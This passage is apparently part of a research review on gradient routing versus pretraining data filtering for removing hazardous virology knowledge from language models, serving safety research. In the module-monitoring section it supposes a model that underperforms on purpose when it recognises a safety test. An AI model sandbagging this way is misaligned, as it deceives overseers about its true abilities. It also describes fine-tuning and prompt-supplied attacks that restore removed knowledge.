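1. **Plant some facts.** Before pretraining, write a few thousand invented facts, such as the year in which a fictitious strain was first isolated, and insert them into the virology papers often enough for an ordinary model to learn them. Divide them at random into $T$ and $V$. Planting them before pretraining matters, because two of the three unlearning methods looked misleadingly robust on the birthdays that Deeb and Roger added by fine-tuning. No routing experiment has included this step. It should be feasible in a model with about a billion parameters, since Ghosal and colleagues could measure knowledge of individual Wikipedia facts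 at that size.

2. **Leave out labels systematically.** Withhold the labels of every paper on coronaviruses, as suggested earlier, instead of a random selection. Put some of the planted facts in those papers and score them separately. Ward and colleagues have tested systematic gaps, but in reinforcement learning and not in pretraining.

3. **Train the reference models.** Train an ordinary model on everything and a filtered model on everything except virology, using complete labels. Choose the length of the filtered run so that its loss on general text matches that of the routed model after deletion. A second filtered model, with the same missing labels as the routed one, would show whether routing is any better than the practical alternative. Shilov and colleagues have matched general ability in this way, for one subject and a model with 254 million parameters. Roland and colleagues compare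 GRAM with filtered models up to 5 billion parameters, but without matching them on general text.

4. **Apply instruction tuning.** Give all the models the same instruction tuning before testing them. For the routed model, do this once with the module attached and once after deleting it. Roland and colleagues have not tested this with GRAM, and Jin and colleagues tested it only on knowledge that they had separated after pretraining.

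5. **Check the outputs and the activations.** Calibrate the token probabilities and examine the per-token losses. Then train new linear and nonlinear probes on the activations of the retained part, which corresponds to the second and third levels of monitoring. The filtered model needs the same probes, because features learned from other text may be enough to recognise some virology. Shilov and colleagues have done the output checks. For probes, the closest equivalent is the set of extra decoders that Cloud and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. A failed probe is weak evidence of removal in any case. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, although suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

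6. **Retrain with increasing amounts of data.** Fine-tune every model on texts containing the facts in $T$, with budgets of perhaps 0.5, 5 and 50 million tokens and several learning rates at each budget. Record the EDL as well as the final loss. The budget has varied in some earlier tests. Cloud and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 stories, and Shilov and colleagues continued until the model had recovered completely. Roland and colleagues used a single budget in each setting.

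7. **Test the facts in $V$.** At each budget, compute how much of the difference between the filtered and the ordinary model the routed model has recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{routed}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on $V$ after retraining. If the ordinary model gets 80% right, the filtered model 30% and the routed model 35%, the share is 5/50, or 10%. Subtracting the filtered model's score removes the effect of guessing and of anything the retraining texts reveal about $V$. If the share stayed near zero as the budget grew, that would be much stronger evidence of removal than any published test of a routed model. An initially low share that later climbed would mean the model still had knowledge that the smaller tests had missed.

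The planted facts can only show whether the model has lost specific information. A model might forget every invented strain and still reason through a virology problem, so a developer would also need to compare the routed and filtered models on practical tasks at each budget. This comparison can't separate recovered skill from newly learned skill as cleanly, but it can show whether someone with the routed model would have a head start.

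## When is routing better than leaving the data out?

Most tests of routing use a model trained on filtered data as the standard for successful removal, so a developer could train that model instead. Filtering is simpler and is the better choice when a developer has good labels and wants only one version of the model. Routing is better when many hazardous documents lack labels, or when different users need different combinations of capabilities. Nearly all the evidence for this comparison comes from pretraining.

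### How well filtering works

A model can't recall a document it never saw, although it may learn the same facts elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous biology knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio. For the multiple-choice test, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a harder version, they didn't show the model the options and checked which answer it gave the highest probability.

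| | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, plus a classifier in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% in the first two rows. Filtering therefore lowered the model's score to about chance when the options were hidden, and removed 40–50% of its margin above chance when they were shown. Filtering barely reduced the model's general ability.

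The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the post-training protections but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Building and running the more compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

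Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). (This is not the Chen who introduced preventative steering.) They used a small classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the lead over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, code, prose and maths did not drop significantly.

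The small effect is hard to interpret because even the unfiltered model had learned little. Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from questions that a model can answer by elimination. The study didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

Filtering also seems to become more effective as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they filtered individual tokens, it did only as well as one trained with 7,000 times less compute. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, since it exceeds the range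 of compute they trained with. But the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects.

### How many missing labels a filter can tolerate

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives three reasons to prefer routing: it works better when labels are missing, allows flexible access control, and lets a developer monitor when a model uses dangerous knowledge.

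The argument about labels is that a capable model will learn dangerous facts from documents the filter missed if those facts help it predict the text. Absorption is supposed to prevent this in a routed model. The post cites Cloud and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, in which half the forest stories were labelled. Routing and deletion raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. GRAM's later results with half the labels missing also favour routing, this time on real subjects. The post also cites the virology experiment, but this is weaker support because it had no filtered model for comparison.

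Shilov and colleagues illustrate how inaccurate real labels can be with a hazardous biology filter that has 44% precision at 98% recall. These figures are for the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used as a first stage, though Shilov and colleagues attribute them to a classifier. The list flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms, such as "coronaviruses" and "viral evolution". Adding the trained classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of pretraining documents removed from 8.42% to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight of every nine documents that the list flagged were harmless.

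So the 44% figure is mainly evidence that filtering wastes harmless text. Routing's advantage is in handling the hazardous documents that a filter misses, and this list missed only about 2% of those in its test set. As a rough estimate, if 1% of the 500 billion pretraining tokens were hazardous, the list left about 100 million hazardous tokens in the data. The model still scored at chance when it couldn't see the answer options.

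A leak of that size evidently did little harm to that model. But in the Spanish experiment, a filter that missed only 7 million tokens let the model learn a lot of Spanish, probably because the same words and grammar recur in every story. So the value of routing depends on how much text the labels miss and how quickly the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need fewer examples, which would make small leaks more serious.

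Text that a filter misses can also be inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, picked up basic French from short quotations. They propose filtering tokens, so that a developer can drop the quotation and keep the page. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the text but produce no gradient. This amounts to gradient routing with a weight of zero everywhere, since the model still receives each flagged token as input but no part of the model learns to predict it.

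They also found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold, accepts losing more harmless text and has enough compute for pretraining. A lower threshold still won't catch documents that the classifier scores as clearly safe. Routing might not handle those either, and Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

A developer may not know how good the labels are. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on documents written by language models, and the best one, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they used it as a second stage in the filter, the trained model's accuracy on the hazardous questions, which the filter was meant to lower, rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This is a better argument for routing than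 the 44% figure, because a developer who can't measure the gaps in the labels needs a method that works despite them.

One commenter on the forum post expected earlier layers to learn the capability from error signals passing back through the removable part. This could happen in the 2024 version because it left many layers unmasked. Shilov and colleagues discard such updates on labelled examples, but unlabelled examples still update every layer.

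### Serving users with different needs

Filtering takes one training run for each version of the model a developer intends to offer, so a company that serves the general public and a group of vetted biologists needs two. Filtering for every combination of the 16 categories of dangerous knowledge listed in the forum post would take $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs, but that count overstates the problem because it includes versions the developer doesn't intend to offer.

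When two versions of a model are needed, the usual argument for routing is that one run produces both. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives this as routing's advantage over filtering. Another way to get both without two full runs is to train on filtered data and add the missing subject afterwards. Roland and colleagues did this with adapters, and it worked about as well as GRAM for a single subject. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn material less well after pretraining, which would favour routing for a large subject.

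O'Brien and colleagues suggest an even simpler arrangement, in which everyone gets the same filtered model but only trusted users can connect it to a database of dual-use documents. This should work for looking up facts but seems less suited to expertise that a model builds up from thousands of papers.

Routing has a clearer advantage when users need many combinations, because GRAM's modules worked together while the adapters interfered with one another. But GRAM's four subjects are very different from the 16 categories in the forum post, which include the model's own values and the knowledge that it is an AI. Labelling every passage related to those would be difficult, and nobody has tested whether routing can isolate anything similar.

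### Turning a module down to see what changes

According to the forum post, a developer can monitor a model by weakening a module in steps and watching how the model's behaviour changes. For example, a model might perform badly on purpose when it recognises a safety test. If its knowledge of testing methods were stored in one module, weakening that module might restore its real performance.

Turning down GRAM's modules changes the model's behaviour smoothly, and Cloud and colleagues could steer a model towards California with a single number, so the mechanism exists. But neither experiment tested a model that was hiding an ability. A change in behaviour could also come from general damage to the model, so the developer would need to turn down an unrelated module as a control. For now, this is a reason to run the experiment on a model that hides an ability, but only a weak reason to choose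 routing over filtering.

### What routing costs

Routing needs the same classifiers as filtering, so it doesn't reduce the labelling work. It also has drawbacks of its own, starting with worse general performance. One commenter on the forum post thought this drawback would determine which method leading developers chose. Later results partly support that view, since SGTM and GRAM both did somewhat worse than filtering on general text.

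Whether a loss of this size matters depends on how many versions of the model the developer needs. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and GRAM's compute ratio of 0.96 on general text holds at that scale. Making up the lost general performance would then take about $4 million of extra training. That is cheap for a developer who would otherwise pay for a second full run, but it has no benefit for a developer releasing a single public model if the labels are good.

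Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. The developer has to sort batches by subject, run several optimisers and choose the size of every module before pretraining starts. Shilov and colleagues point out that they used simple transformers instead of modern mixture-of-experts models. Jin and colleagues note that these routing methods can't be applied to a model that has already finished pretraining, because its knowledge is spread across the parameters. Filtering has the same drawback, so with either method, a developer who discovers a new hazard after training has to train the model again.

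The developer also has to keep the routed model secure. Until the developer deletes the modules, anyone who steals the weights gets everything the modules learned. An intruder or a dishonest or careless employee could also change the setting that controls which modules a user gets. Users can't switch a module on by writing a clever prompt, which is an improvement on training a model to refuse, but a filtered model has no module to steal or switch on.

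Much of this risk comes from keeping a full-capability version at all. A developer who trains a public model on filtered data and a second model on unfiltered data for trusted users also risks theft of the second model. Routing adds the risk that a configuration error exposes the dangerous version, because both versions share one set of weights.

For models with public weights, the choice depends on how well the model resists retraining after the developer has deleted the modules. SGTM and GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, but the attack on GRAM used only half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million on their filtered models. Until someone tests a large routed model against an attack of that size, the evidence for public release is stronger for filtering.

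### When dangerous knowledge is also useful

Growing a virus in cell culture can be a step in making a vaccine or a weapon. If a developer classifies text about it as hazardous, the public model becomes less useful to vaccine researchers. Otherwise, the model keeps part of the dangerous capability. Anthropic describes this as an open problem for both filtering and routing, since some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

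When Chen and colleagues filtered the training data too aggressively, the model lost mainly ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues limited the damage by replacing removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the model still trained on plenty of science. Token filtering also helps. When medical knowledge was reduced to the same level, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models were better at biology than their document-filtered ones.

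With routing, a developer still has to decide which data to isolate, but a mistake is easier to correct. If the virology module turns out to hold something that vaccine researchers need, the developer can switch it on for them. If the data had been filtered out instead, the developer would have to train the model on the missing text.

O'Brien and colleagues think removing data works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to toxicity to avoid it. Removing knowledge seems not to cause the same problem, since Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

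### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Removing knowledge from the weights doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, and models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. They are probably right, since routing is meant to preserve a model's general ability to read and reason.

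The test was easy because each abstract contained the answer. It shows that a filtered model can read a biology paper, not that it can help someone carry out a project. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search for hundreds of papers and combine them.

The researchers had some success with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every defence failed. In a forum post, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that even aggressive filtering won't remain effective as models become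 more capable. The same concern applies to a routed model after its modules have been deleted.

### Do any commercial models use routing?

Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories already include basic data filtering in their safety measures, although O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

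There is no evidence that any production model has been trained with routing. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models, and the research papers on routing don't report production use by any other company. Other companies could still have used it without disclosing it.
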